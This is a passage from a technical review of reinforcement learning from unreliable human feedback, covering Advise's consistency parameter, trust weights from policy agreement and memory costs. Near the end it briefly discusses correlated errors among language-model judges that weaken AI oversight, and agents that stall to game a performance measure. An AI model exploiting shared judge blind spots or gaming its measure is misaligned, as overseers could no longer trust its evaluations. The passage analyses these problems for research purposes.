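Suppose the teacher has labelled an action "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If the action is optimal, each "right" has probability C and each "wrong" has probability 1 − C, so the probability of these labels is proportional to Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ. If the action is not optimal, the exponents change places and the expression becomes Cᵛ(1 − C)ᵘ. Griffith and colleagues assume that the two possibilities are equally likely before any feedback arrives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is optimal is then the first expression divided by the sum of both. Dividing everything by Cᵛ(1 − C)ᵛ leaves only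 the difference Δ = u − v:

P(optimal) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8 and two "right" labels, this gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Twelve "right" and ten "wrong" labels give the same result, even though a teacher who contradicts themselves that often is probably close to guessing. The formula treats C as known, so contradictory labels can't lower C.

The derivation also assumes that labels are independent, given whether the action is optimal. At C = 0.8, each net "right" multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by 4, so ten "right" labels from one uncorrected misunderstanding multiply the odds by more than a million.

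The first formula judges each action separately, so a state may have several optimal actions. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed instead that the teacher has a single best action in mind. If action a is the best one, all the others are not, so the labels on the other actions become evidence too. Multiplying the probabilities of all these labels gives the feedback policy:

π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

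The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each net "right" multiplies the odds of an action against any other action by C/(1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8, about 1.2 when C is 0.55, and 1 when C is 0.5.

One reviewer of the paper found the single-action assumption too strong. Griffith and colleagues replied that people would choose one action far more often than the alternatives, and that the assumption gets more information from each label because approving one action also counts against the rest. If a teacher approves two actions, both still become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly.

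### Multiplying the two policies

The agent combines what it has learned from the teacher with what it has learned from reward by multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

This is the correct way to combine two sources if they are independent given which action is optimal. Suppose a state has two actions, and the reward policy gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The teacher has given the first action two net "right" labels and has said nothing about the second. If C is 0.8, the products are

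first action: 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.192
second action: 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.028

The first action's probability is 0.192 / 0.220 = 0.873. If C is 0.55, the products are 0.0908 and 0.1418, and the first action's probability is 0.390. The same two labels reverse the agent's preference in the first case but change it only slightly in the second.

The choice of formula and the value of C matter about equally. Cederborg and colleagues used the first formula, which assigns 0.5 to an action without labels. With C = 0.8, the products become 0.3 × 0.941 and 0.7 × 0.5, so the first action gets a probability of 0.447 and the agent still prefers the second.

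Another reviewer objected that multiplication gives both policies equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues answered that the probabilities already account for reliability. When C is near 0.5, the feedback policy is almost uniform, and multiplying by it leaves the reward policy almost unchanged.

The answer holds only if the reward policy's probabilities reflect its uncertainty equally well. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. The agent repeatedly draws a value for every action, and the share of draws in which an action's value is highest is its probability of being optimal. This learner tends to become confident too early, so Griffith and colleagues added an exploration setting and tuned it by hand for each game. Advise therefore needs tuning beyond its single parameter,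 C.

Several later versions of Advise use Boltzmann exploration for the reward policy, which makes them closely related to action biasing. Under the second formula, multiplying the policies has the same effect as adding τ × ln[C/(1 − C)] points to an action's Q-value for each net "right". With a temperature τ of 1.5 and C = 0.8, each label is worth about 2.1 points. A few labels can therefore decide the agent's choice early on, when Q-values are near zero. They matter much less once the agent has learned that one move leads to a 500-point win and another to the ghost. The teacher's influence fades without a schedule, but its size depends on τ as well as on C, and designers usually choose τ for other reasons.

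Learning from reward does not always completely cancel a bad teacher's influence. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a small example. One action earns 1 point, the other earns nothing, and the teacher's policy puts 99 per cent on the worthless one. An ε-greedy agent that has learned the right answer still gives the worthless action a small probability, say 0.001. Multiplying by the teacher's policy raises that to about 9 per cent. At C = 0.8, three or four net labels from a teacher are enough to produce odds of 99 to 1. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, can reduce the bad action's probability to zero, and the multiplication then has no effect.

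### The Pac-Man and Frogger tests

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in their small Pac-Man game and in Frogger, where a frog crosses a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. All four methods used Bayesian Q-learning. The feedback came from a simulated teacher, built from a person's hand labels of the optimal actions in every state. Where several actions were optimal, the experimenters took 10 points off the reward for all but one. This guaranteed that the single-action assumption held, which favours Advise.

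The other three methods converted each label into points and multiplied the points by a weight. The weight for a state and action rose whenever a label arrived and fell slightly at every step without one. This resembles the rule in simultaneous TAMER+RL, so the experiment roughly compares using a schedule to using a stated reliability.

The table shows how much more reward each method collected over 300 episodes than the unaided learner, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A score of zero means the teacher made no difference, and a negative score means the agent would have done better alone. The original table appears to swap the L and C values of the two middle conditions, so the values here follow the paper's text.

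| Feedback | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Inconsistent (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Infrequent (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
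| | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Advise had the highest score in six of the eight tests. Its main advantage was that it never did much harm. With an inconsistent teacher in Pac-Man, every other method made the agent perform worse than it did with no teacher, and control sharing made it far worse. Advise gave the inconsistent teacher's labels almost no weight and matched the unaided learner.

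Action biasing beat Advise by 0.25 to 0.13 in Pac-Man with moderate feedback. Griffith and colleagues think action biasing gave the teacher too much influence, but that feedback was frequent enough for this to push the agent towards the goal without trapping it in loops. If so, the most accurate weight does not always produce the fastest learning.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Advise received the true value of C in every condition, while the experimenters tuned the other methods for the ideal teacher and then kept those settings. They argue that knowing C would not have helped the other methods much, because C does not determine how many points a label should be worth. When they varied the points per label in action biasing in a follow-up test, values of 500 and 1,000 worked well with the moderate teacher, but the best value with the inconsistent teacher was zero, which means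 ignoring the teacher. A designer who picks a number of points is therefore implicitly guessing at C. Unlike C, the best settings also depended on the size of the game.

### When the stated reliability is wrong

Griffith and colleagues also tested wrong estimates of C, using a teacher whose true C was 0.8 and who responded to half the actions. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent wasted most of the feedback and learned about as slowly as it did without a teacher. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster in both games than with the correct value.

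Despite the second result, Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially when feedback is infrequent. As the estimate approaches 1, the action with the highest net count gets all the probability, and the reward policy can only break ties. A single mistaken "wrong" can then rule out the best action. Frequent feedback soon corrects this, because the agent tries the other actions and the teacher marks those "wrong" too, but the mistake may last if feedback is rare. Griffith and colleagues recommend using the closest overestimate of C, which is hard to do without knowing C.

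Their test also covered only teachers who were right more often than not. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, fixed the estimate of C at 0.8 in the same Pac-Man game, varied the true value much more widely, and found that a wrong estimate severely damaged performance. When the true C is 0.2, the labels are wrong four times out of five, but the agent treats them as good evidence.

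Even a good teacher may not have a constant C. A reviewer of the Advise paper described how trainers teach a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it, so behaviour that was "right" early in training is no longer right later. Griffith and colleagues replied that the feedback still steers exploration towards the useful states, and that the values the agent learns from reward should produce the right behaviour once the teacher stops. This is plausible, but Advise never discards a label, so twenty early "right" labels need twenty later "wrong" ones to cancel them. In simultaneous TAMER+RL, the influence of old feedback fades by itself.

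Griffith and colleagues concluded that a fixed C may be inadequate for real people and named estimating it during training as a main direction for future work.

### Estimating C during training

The first method to estimate C, the reliability of a teacher's feedback, for Advise used machines as teachers. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent for a wristband that recognizes what its wearer is doing. The agent chooses between two ways of analyzing the motion data, one of which is more accurate but drains the battery faster. Motion detectors and cameras around the home give it feedback based on whether their results match the wristband's. The reliability of each sensor wasn't known beforehand, so the agent estimated a separate C for each. In tests on recorded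 data from ten people, it learned faster than plain Q-learning and reached a higher level of performance.

The 2021 version works in much the same way. To judge a teacher, the agent needs to know which actions are optimal, and the reward policy provides a provisional answer. For each labelled action, the agent starts with C = 0.5 and alternates between two calculations. It first combines the reward policy with the labels to find P, the probability that the action is optimal. It then updates C to the share of labels that were probably correct:

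C ← [P × (number of "right") + (1 − P) × (number of "wrong")] / (number of labels)

Suppose a state has two actions, and one of them has three "right" labels and one "wrong". If the reward policy gives that action a probability of 0.9, the first pass gives C = (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4 = 0.70. The higher C gives the labels more weight, which raises P, and C settles at about 0.74. If the reward policy gives the action a probability of 0.1, the same labels produce a C of about 0.26, which implies that the teacher is usually wrong. If the reward policy gives both actions equal probability, C stays at 0.5.

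The estimate is therefore only as good as the reward policy, which is poor early in training, when a teacher would help most. An agent with a mistaken policy could misjudge a good teacher and reverse their feedback. To reduce this risk, Yamagata and colleagues average the estimates over the states the agent visits and give more weight to states with many labels and large Q-values. Large Q-values roughly indicate experience, but only if all Q-values start near zero. Yamagata and colleagues also point out that a low estimate may mean that the reward function, rather than the teacher, needs checking.

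In the main test, eight simulated teachers had values of C spread between 0.2 and 0.9, and each responded to a fifth of the actions. The estimates of C all converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher. In tests with one teacher at a time, a teacher with a C of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because the agent learned to reverse the labels.

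*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) replaced the single estimate with a probability distribution over each teacher's C, so that a few labels don't make the agent too sure of that value. It compared this method with a fixed C of 0.8 in Pac-Man, with four teachers whose true values were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The agent that estimated C did well with all four teachers, while the fixed value did badly whenever it was wrong. But the fixed value gave the best result when it was right, so a designer who really knows C does better to fix it than to have the agent estimate it.

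Erskine and colleagues also tried the method on insulin dosing for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, with four teachers whose C ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. Without teachers, the agent kept a simulated adult's blood glucose in the healthy range 60.6 per cent of the time during training. Feedback on randomly chosen actions raised this to 80.4 per cent, and feedback on the actions the agent was least sure about raised it to 88.6 per cent. No agent in that test used the feedback with a fixed C, so these gains reflect the combined benefit of using feedback and estimating C.

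*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) takes a related approach to advice in tasks where the agent cannot see the full state. The agent treats the adviser's reliability as another unknown part of its situation and updates its estimate of that reliability as suggestions arrive. It can also choose when to ask for a suggestion, but asking carries a penalty.

The extensions of Advise use a single C for each teacher across all states, and were tested with simulated teachers or sensors. Yamagata and colleagues suggested estimating C separately for groups of states, which could help identify a teacher who is unreliable only in certain situations.

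## Measuring trust by agreement with several candidate policies

In *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, Sridharan (2011) describes an agent that keeps several policies it has learned from the reward function, called candidate policies, and measures how often the teacher's choices match theirs. The agent gives a high trust weight to a teacher who often agrees with the best candidates. Yamagata and colleagues (2021) later judged each teacher against a single reward policy.

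### From matches to a trust weight

The agent starts without a teacher. It generates many policies by varying the settings of its learning algorithm, scores each one with a performance measure, such as lines cleared per game in Tetris, and keeps the N best. To act, it picks one of these at random, with a probability proportional to the policy's score.

When a teacher begins to give feedback, the agent learns a separate policy from it. The agent then counts how often this feedback policy chooses the same action as each candidate. The share of matching choices is the degree of match, m. The trust weight is the average degree of match, in which candidates with a higher performance, pm, count for more:

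w = (pm₁ × m₁ + … + pm_N × m_N) / (pm₁ + … + pm_N)

Aerolla (2011), in *Incorporating Human And Environmental Feedback For Robust Performance In Agent Domains*, a master's thesis under Sridharan's supervision, describes this calculation for Tetris with five candidates. Suppose they have these scores and matches:

| Candidate | Lines cleared | Chance of selection | Degree of match |
|---|---|---|---|
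| 1 | 18,000 | 25.7% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 21.4% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 17.1% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 12.9% | 0.4 |

The products of lines and matches add up to 45,700. Dividing that by the total number of lines, 70,000, gives a trust weight w of 0.653. The plain average of the five matches is 0.62. The agent then takes the action with the highest R + w × H, where R is the action's score from reward and H is its score from feedback.

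Aerolla's steps, read literally, require a separate teaching session with each of the five policies. Sridharan's version needs only one feedback policy, which the agent compares with all the candidates. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz point out in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* that the agent still has to store N + 1 policies.

After each episode, the agent updates the weight:

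new w = (previous score × old w + latest score × latest match) / (previous score + latest score)

If the previous episode cleared 15,000 lines and the latest cleared 5,000 with a match of 0.3, the weight falls from 0.653 to (15,000 × 0.653 + 5,000 × 0.3) / 20,000 = 0.565.

Oddly, under this rule a teacher whose bad feedback ruins a game loses less trust than one whose bad feedback does less damage. If the latest episode had cleared only 500 lines, the weight would have fallen only to 0.642. This protection lasts for one episode. If the next game clears 15,000 lines, again with a match of 0.3, the weight drops to 0.311, because the ruined game now counts for very little. When successive games score the same, each update moves the weight halfway to the latest match. Sridharan wanted a quick response because teachers get tired or bored, but it also lets one unusual game move the weight a long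 way.

Sridharan calls the scheme bootstrap learning because each signal can, in principle, be used to judge the other. Given enough feedback, the agent could treat the feedback policy as correct and calculate a weight for the reward function in the same way. In the experiments, the weight on reward stayed at 1 and only the teacher's weight changed.

### The Tetris and Keepaway experiments

Four people with very little knowledge of the games taught the agents. They knew which actions were available and what counted as a good score, but nothing about the learning algorithms.

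A Tetris board of 20 by 10 squares has about 2²⁰⁰ states, so the agent described it with 21 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. The main learner used the cross-entropy method, which draws many random sets of weights for these features, keeps the sets that play best, and draws new sets from a distribution fitted to them. Each set of weights defines a policy, so the method produces many candidate policies.

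Aerolla first measured how well each source performed alone. Q-learning cleared at most about 38 lines after roughly 200 games. The best of three teachers trained a TAMER agent to clear about 150 lines after seven games. A policy gradient learner reached about 6,000 lines after 10,000 games, and the cross-entropy method about 18,000.

Sridharan then compared three versions of the cross-entropy learner: one with no teacher, one with the trust weight from matching, and one with a weight that shrank after every episode, like the weights in Knox and Stone's 2010 experiment. Each point on the learning curves is an average of 20 trials. The participants gave feedback about twice per game and never more than five times. The agent with the matching weight cleared significantly more lines than the other two. Matching also improved the policy gradient learner, though Sridharan did not test a shrinking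 weight with it.

It is hard to see how two responses per game could improve play so much. Clearing a line removes ten squares and each piece adds four, so a game of 18,000 lines takes about 45,000 pieces. The responses would have to influence tens of thousands of moves through the feedback model, yet agents trained on feedback alone cleared about 150 lines. The amount of teaching is also unclear. Two responses in each of 5,000 games, over 20 trials, would come to 200,000 responses from four people. They presumably taught for only part of the training, but Sridharan does not say which part.

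The shrinking weight may also have been a weak baseline. At Knox and Stone's rate, it would have fallen almost to zero within a few hundred games, while the learning curves run to 5,000. A constant weight might have beaten it too, but Sridharan did not test one. The experiment therefore shows that lasting feedback helped, but not that matching was the reason.

The second task was Keepaway, a part of simulated robot soccer in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers inside a 20-metre square. Performance is measured by how long they succeed. The keepers learned with SARSA(λ) from 13 distances and angles. Aerolla had the keepers act every 500 milliseconds instead of every 100, to give people time to respond. The participants responded at most twice per episode and deliberately gave wrong feedback about one time in ten.

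Keepers with a teacher held the ball longer than keepers that learned from reward alone. They did best when Sridharan used a gamma curve to spread the credit for each response over recent actions, as Knox and colleagues had done. He also tried combining the signals as R × (1 + H^w), but this helped much less, and he concluded that it did not reflect the true relationship between them. The arithmetic may partly explain this. The trust weight w has no effect if a "right" counts as 1, because 1 raised to any power is still 1, and if a "wrong" counts as −1, a fractional power of it is not a real number.

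An earlier technical report, *Bootstrap Learning and Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Performance in Agent Domains* (Sridharan and Aerolla, 2011), appears to describe the same experiments. It gives the significance level as 95 per cent, while the later conference paper gives 99 per cent.

Neither version varies the teachers' accuracy in steps or the number of candidates, so the results don't show whether five policies work better than two or twenty. Sridharan writes that the agent quickly revised its weights after wrong feedback, but he reports only the scores, so a reader cannot check whether the weights followed the teachers' quality. He names more participants and varying amounts of noise as future work.

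### What a match shows

Agreement can be evidence of accuracy. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) started from the intuition that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree. They combined this with logical constraints, such as mutually exclusive categories, and estimated the classifiers' accuracy to within a few per cent on four real data sets without knowing any of the right answers.

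How much a match reveals about a teacher depends on the policy on the other side. The figures below are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose there are four actions, one of which is right. The teacher picks it with probability t and the policy with probability p. Their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong actions. They then match with probability

t × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p) / 3

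| Teacher | Match with a 90%-accurate policy | Match with a 40%-accurate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 40% |
| Right 80% of the time | 73% | 36% |
| Random | 25% | 25% |
| Always wrong | 3% | 20% |

A teacher who is right 80 per cent of the time gets a trust weight of 0.73 from the strong policy and 0.36 from the weak one. Weighting the candidates by performance does not solve this, because the formula divides by their total performance, so five candidates that each clear 9 lines produce the same weight as five that each clear 9,000.

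The weight also moves in the wrong direction during training. It matters only in states where the teacher and the policy disagree, because when they agree the agent does the same thing whatever the weight is. The 80 per cent teacher is right in 75 per cent of its disagreements with the weak policy, but in only 29 per cent of its disagreements with the strong policy, which is right in 66 per cent of them. The agent should therefore rely on the teacher more while its policy is weak, but matching gives the teacher half as much weight then as it does when the policy is strong. Training the candidates before the teacher arrives makes the weight more accurate, but the teacher can then no longer save the agent its early attempts, which is usually the reason for having a teacher.

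A random teacher still scores 25 per cent, and would score 50 per cent with two actions. The designer can correct for this by subtracting the chance level from m and rescaling to get (m − 0.25) / 0.75. With the strong policy, the 80 per cent teacher gets 0.64, the random teacher gets zero, and the teacher who is always wrong gets −0.29, so the agent would reverse that teacher's feedback. Sridharan's weight cannot fall below zero as long as the performance scores are positive, so his agent can ignore such a teacher but cannot learn by reversing the feedback.

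The chance level is harder to find when some actions are more common than others. If a teacher and a policy each choose "drop" 70 per cent of the time in Tetris and the other three actions 10 per cent each, they match 52 per cent of the time even if they choose without looking at the board. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) deals with a similar problem in comparing language models. It proposes a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance.

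### Whether more candidates add evidence

Comparing several sources can, under the right conditions, reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose there are two actions and each source is equally accurate whichever action is right. A source's edge is twice its accuracy minus 1, so a source that guesses at random has an edge of 0 and one that is always right has an edge of 1. If the sources' errors are independent, twice the rate at which two sources agree, minus 1, equals the product of their edges.

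Take a teacher who is right 80 per cent of the time and two policies that are right 90 and 70 per cent of the time. Their edges are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The agent cannot see these, but it can count how often each pair agrees, which gives it the three products:

teacher and first policy: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
teacher and second policy: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
first and second policy: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of the teacher's edge, 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36, so the edge is 0.6 and the accuracy is 80 per cent. The calculation assumes that the teacher does better than chance, since an edge of −0.6 has the same square. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same product structure for larger groups and proves that its estimates converge to the true accuracies when errors are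 independent.

Sridharan's average does not use this information, since his agent never compares the candidates with each other. Adding the calculation to his method would be risky. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors may be nearly independent when advisers have not communicated, or when algorithms have different design principles or sources of information. Candidate policies come from one algorithm and one reward function, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If the 70 per cent policy in the example repeats every mistake of the 90 per cent policy, the two agree 80 per cent of the time instead of 66, and the calculation gives the teacher's accuracy as 72 per cent instead of 80.

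Five similar candidates may therefore provide little more evidence than one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) similarly cites a result that a panel of nine language models grading other models' answers provided about as much independent information as two. Sridharan's candidates would be more informative if they came from different learning algorithms.

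### When the teacher shares the policy's mistakes

A teacher can also make the same mistakes as the candidate policies. In Tetris, for example, a beginner and a half-trained policy might both take any chance to clear a line, even when this leaves a hole that causes trouble later. The agent would count each shared mistake as evidence that the teacher is reliable.

Gorbett and colleagues calculate how often two judges make the same mistake. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

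p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two judges with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent are both wrong 0.5 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. If the better judge errs only where the other does, both are wrong 5 per cent of the time, although neither has become less accurate.

By the same reasoning, the degree of match can be misleading. A teacher who is right 80 per cent of the time may match a policy that is right 90 per cent of the time anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The match is 90 per cent if the teacher repeats all the policy's mistakes and so cannot correct any of them. It is 70 per cent if the two are never wrong in the same state, in which case the teacher is right wherever the policy is wrong. Matching therefore gives the more useful teacher the lower weight. This is the most serious objection to matching, because it applies even when the candidate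 policies are good.

Language models can also serve as teachers, and several studies have measured how often they make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false claims. Of the claims that both models in a pair accepted, up to 37 per cent were false. Choosing models from different families helped very little. In tests with simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims among those that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses 2,485 pairs of models and finds that, when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. With four possible answers, independent and evenly spread errors would give 33 per cent. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers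 more often, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve. These results make independent errors a poor default assumption, although they don't measure how often a person shares mistakes with a Tetris policy.

Contradictions can reveal some of the errors two judges share, even without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both judges accept both claims in a pair, they share an error. In their example, both judges accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds these 6 but misses the other 4, where both judges are consistently wrong.

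Consistent mistakes are just as hard to find in reinforcement learning. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) tested an agent in a grid world where a simulated adviser was wrong in one state. The agent judged the advice by both its consistency over time and the total reward that followed. It learned faster than an agent with a simple schedule when the wrong advice varied at random, but not when the adviser suggested the same wrong move every time.

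### Scales and performance measures

The formula R + w × H uses the share of matching choices as the weight w, but that share, like Griffith and colleagues' C, does not determine how many points of reward a teacher's approval is worth. Suppose H runs from −1 to +1. At a weight of 0.653, feedback can change the difference between two actions by at most 1.3 points. If their reward scores differ by 100, as they easily can in Pac-Man, even a fully trusted teacher cannot change the agent's choice. If they differ by 0.01, a teacher with a weight of only 0.05 can change it. Knox and Stone set the maximum weight for action biasing in Mountain Car to 100, whereas a share of matches cannot exceed 1.

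Sridharan does not describe a conversion between the two scores. He suggests that the degree of match could be a count of matching choices, which would make the weight grow with the length of the game. A designer could put both scores on a common scale first, or multiply the degree of match by a constant tuned for each task.

The performance measure also needs care, because the formula works only with positive scores. In Mountain Car, where every step subtracts a point, one candidate might score −100 and another −300. The formula then gives the worse candidate three quarters of the influence. In Pac-Man, two candidates' scores of +500 and −500 add up to zero, so the formula divides by zero. Lines cleared and seconds of possession avoid both problems.

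The measure must also reflect what the designer wants. If it gives high scores to agents that stall to keep a game going, the N best candidates will be those that stall best, and the teacher who approves of stalling will earn the most trust. Adding candidates does not fix this, since the agent selects all of them by the same measure.

### Later methods

The later methods below also compare a teacher with what the agent has learned, but they don't store a set of candidate policies. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) compared advice with a single neural network that estimates Q-values. They avoided the problem of scale by never adding the two signals. Their agent searched for an object in a copy of the game Minecraft, and at each step it followed the network, followed the adviser or moved at random.

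The probability of listening rises by 0.4 per cent when the adviser and the network choose the same action and falls by 0.2 per cent when they differ. It also moves 0.1 per cent towards one half at each step. Below one half, the probability therefore tends to rise as long as the two agree on more than about 17 per cent of steps. With four actions, a random adviser would agree with the network on 25 per cent of steps, so the agent would still listen to it about half the time.

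Lin and colleagues used a simulated adviser. With perfect advice, their agent learned faster than an unaided one on the harder of two maps, but comparing the advice with the network slightly slowed the agent's learning. With less accurate advice, the comparison seemed to cancel the adviser's benefit, and they call the comparison's value unclear. Having the agent turn to the adviser when the network's prediction errors were large worked better. This fits the illustration with the weak policy, since an agent that makes large errors needs advice most and is least able to judge it.

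Counting matches also gives every disagreement the same weight, although a teacher who picks the second-best move may be nearly as good as one who picks the best. Asmar and Kochenderfer account for how much worse the suggested action is. They assume that an adviser suggests each action with a probability proportional to e^(λQ), where Q is the action's Q-value and λ is the adviser's reliability. If three actions have Q-values of 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 1 suggests them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and one with λ = 0 picks at random. A suggestion of the best action therefore doubles the odds that λ is 1 rather than 0, while a suggestion of the second-best multiplies them by about 0.7 and a suggestion of the worst by about 0.27.

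They tested this in Tag, a pursuit game. With no adviser, the agent averaged −10.7 points per round. With a poor adviser (λ = 1), it averaged −13.7 when it followed every suggestion and −8.0 when it estimated λ during play, the same as an agent given λ in advance. With a much better adviser (λ = 5), the estimating agent scored −2.8 and the one that followed every suggestion scored −3.3. These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. The agent had a model of the game and calculated its Q-values before any advice arrived, so it had a good standard to compare the advice against. The simulated advisers also followed exactly the formula that the agent assumed.

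In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) measure trust by agreement without a programmed reward function. Several teachers compare pairs of recorded behaviours and say which they prefer. The agent learns a shared reward model and a trust value α for each teacher. If the model scores the first behaviour 2 points above the second, a teacher with α = 1 should prefer the first 88 per cent of the time, one with α = 0 half the time, and one with α = −1 only 12 per cent of the time. The agent raises α for teachers who agree with the model and reverses the preferences of those who consistently oppose it.

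In a simulated robot-arm task with three reliable teachers and one who tended to prefer the worse behaviour, their agent succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. An agent that trusted all four equally stayed near zero, and one that learned from the true reward reached 100 per cent.

Agreement alone does not show which side is right. Reversing the reward model and every trust value at once leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, so the data fit both versions equally well. In 200 runs without a robot, the majority set the reward model's direction when the model started at zero. Three reliable teachers and one opponent always led to the correct version, while one reliable teacher and three opponents always led to the reversed one. When the model started with large random values, the reliable majority prevailed in only 36 per cent of runs, because the teachers who happened to agree with the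 random start gained trust and then reinforced it.

Sridharan's agent has a safeguard here because its candidate policies come from a programmed reward function, not from the teachers. However, poor candidates could start the same kind of loop, in which the agent trusts the teachers who share its mistakes. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that the agent may reverse the views of a legitimate minority when people disagree about the goal itself.

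Other recent methods base trust on evidence other than agreement. *CADENT* (2026) describes a learner that sets its reliance on a teacher separately for each state and action, according to how stable its own Q-value is. It keeps a running average of the size of its recent corrections to that value, and relies more on its own value as the average falls. This avoids comparing policies, but a stable value can still be wrong. If rewards are rare and the learner has received only zeros in some region, it has nothing to correct there and will rely on its own value despite having learned nothing. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) instead bases trust on whether a teacher's confidence goes together with higher returns, which also requires no candidate policies.

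## Memory and computation as the state space grows

Matching uses N candidate policies and one learned from feedback. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues object that these N + 1 policies can take a lot of memory as the state space grows. They give no figures, but the memory needed is easy to calculate.

### Counting the tables

Griffith and colleagues used a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states and five actions. A table with one entry per state-action pair has 166,800 entries and takes 1.3 MB at eight bytes per entry. Six tables, one for each of five candidates and one for the feedback policy, take 8 MB, which a modern computer can easily hold. But each new variable multiplies the number of states. If the designer adds three variables with ten possible values each, one table takes 1.3 GB and six take 8 GB.

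Most of that memory is unnecessary. The degree of match depends only on which action a candidate would choose, so once a candidate stops learning, the agent can store that action for each state and discard the Q-values. This takes one byte per state, or 0.17 MB for five frozen candidates in the original game. The agent still needs a full table of reward scores for the policy it is using and another for the feedback policy, but so does any agent that learns separately from a teacher and a reward function. Without its Q-values, a frozen candidate has no scores to add to the teacher's, so the agent has to act from one policy instead of drawing from all five.

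Kessler Faulkner and colleagues say that their algorithm, REPaIR, uses less space. REPaIR judges feedback by the total reward of the episodes in which it occurred, so it stores the highest total seen for each combination of state, action and feedback. If feedback is either "right" or "wrong", this takes two tables. These are in addition to the tables of the method REPaIR works on top of, such as policy shaping, which has one table of Q-values and one of label counts.

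| What the agent stores | 33,360 states | 33.36 million states |
|---|---|---|
| One Q-table | 1.3 MB | 1.3 GB |
| Five full candidates and a feedback policy | 8.0 MB | 8.0 GB |
| Two full tables and five frozen candidates | 2.8 MB | 2.8 GB |
| REPaIR with policy shaping | 5.3 MB | 5.3 GB |

REPaIR therefore needs a third less memory than five full candidates would, but almost twice as much as a version with frozen ones. The difference did not matter in the tasks Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested. Their simulated task, in which an agent sorts up to sixteen objects into two bins, has 153 states, so even six full tables would take only 37 KB.

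All four rows grow at the same rate. Cutting six tables to one reduces memory by a factor of six, but adding one variable with ten values increases it by a factor of ten, which more than cancels the saving. The objection is correct for tables, but the tables themselves are a much bigger problem than the number of policies.

### The larger Frogger test

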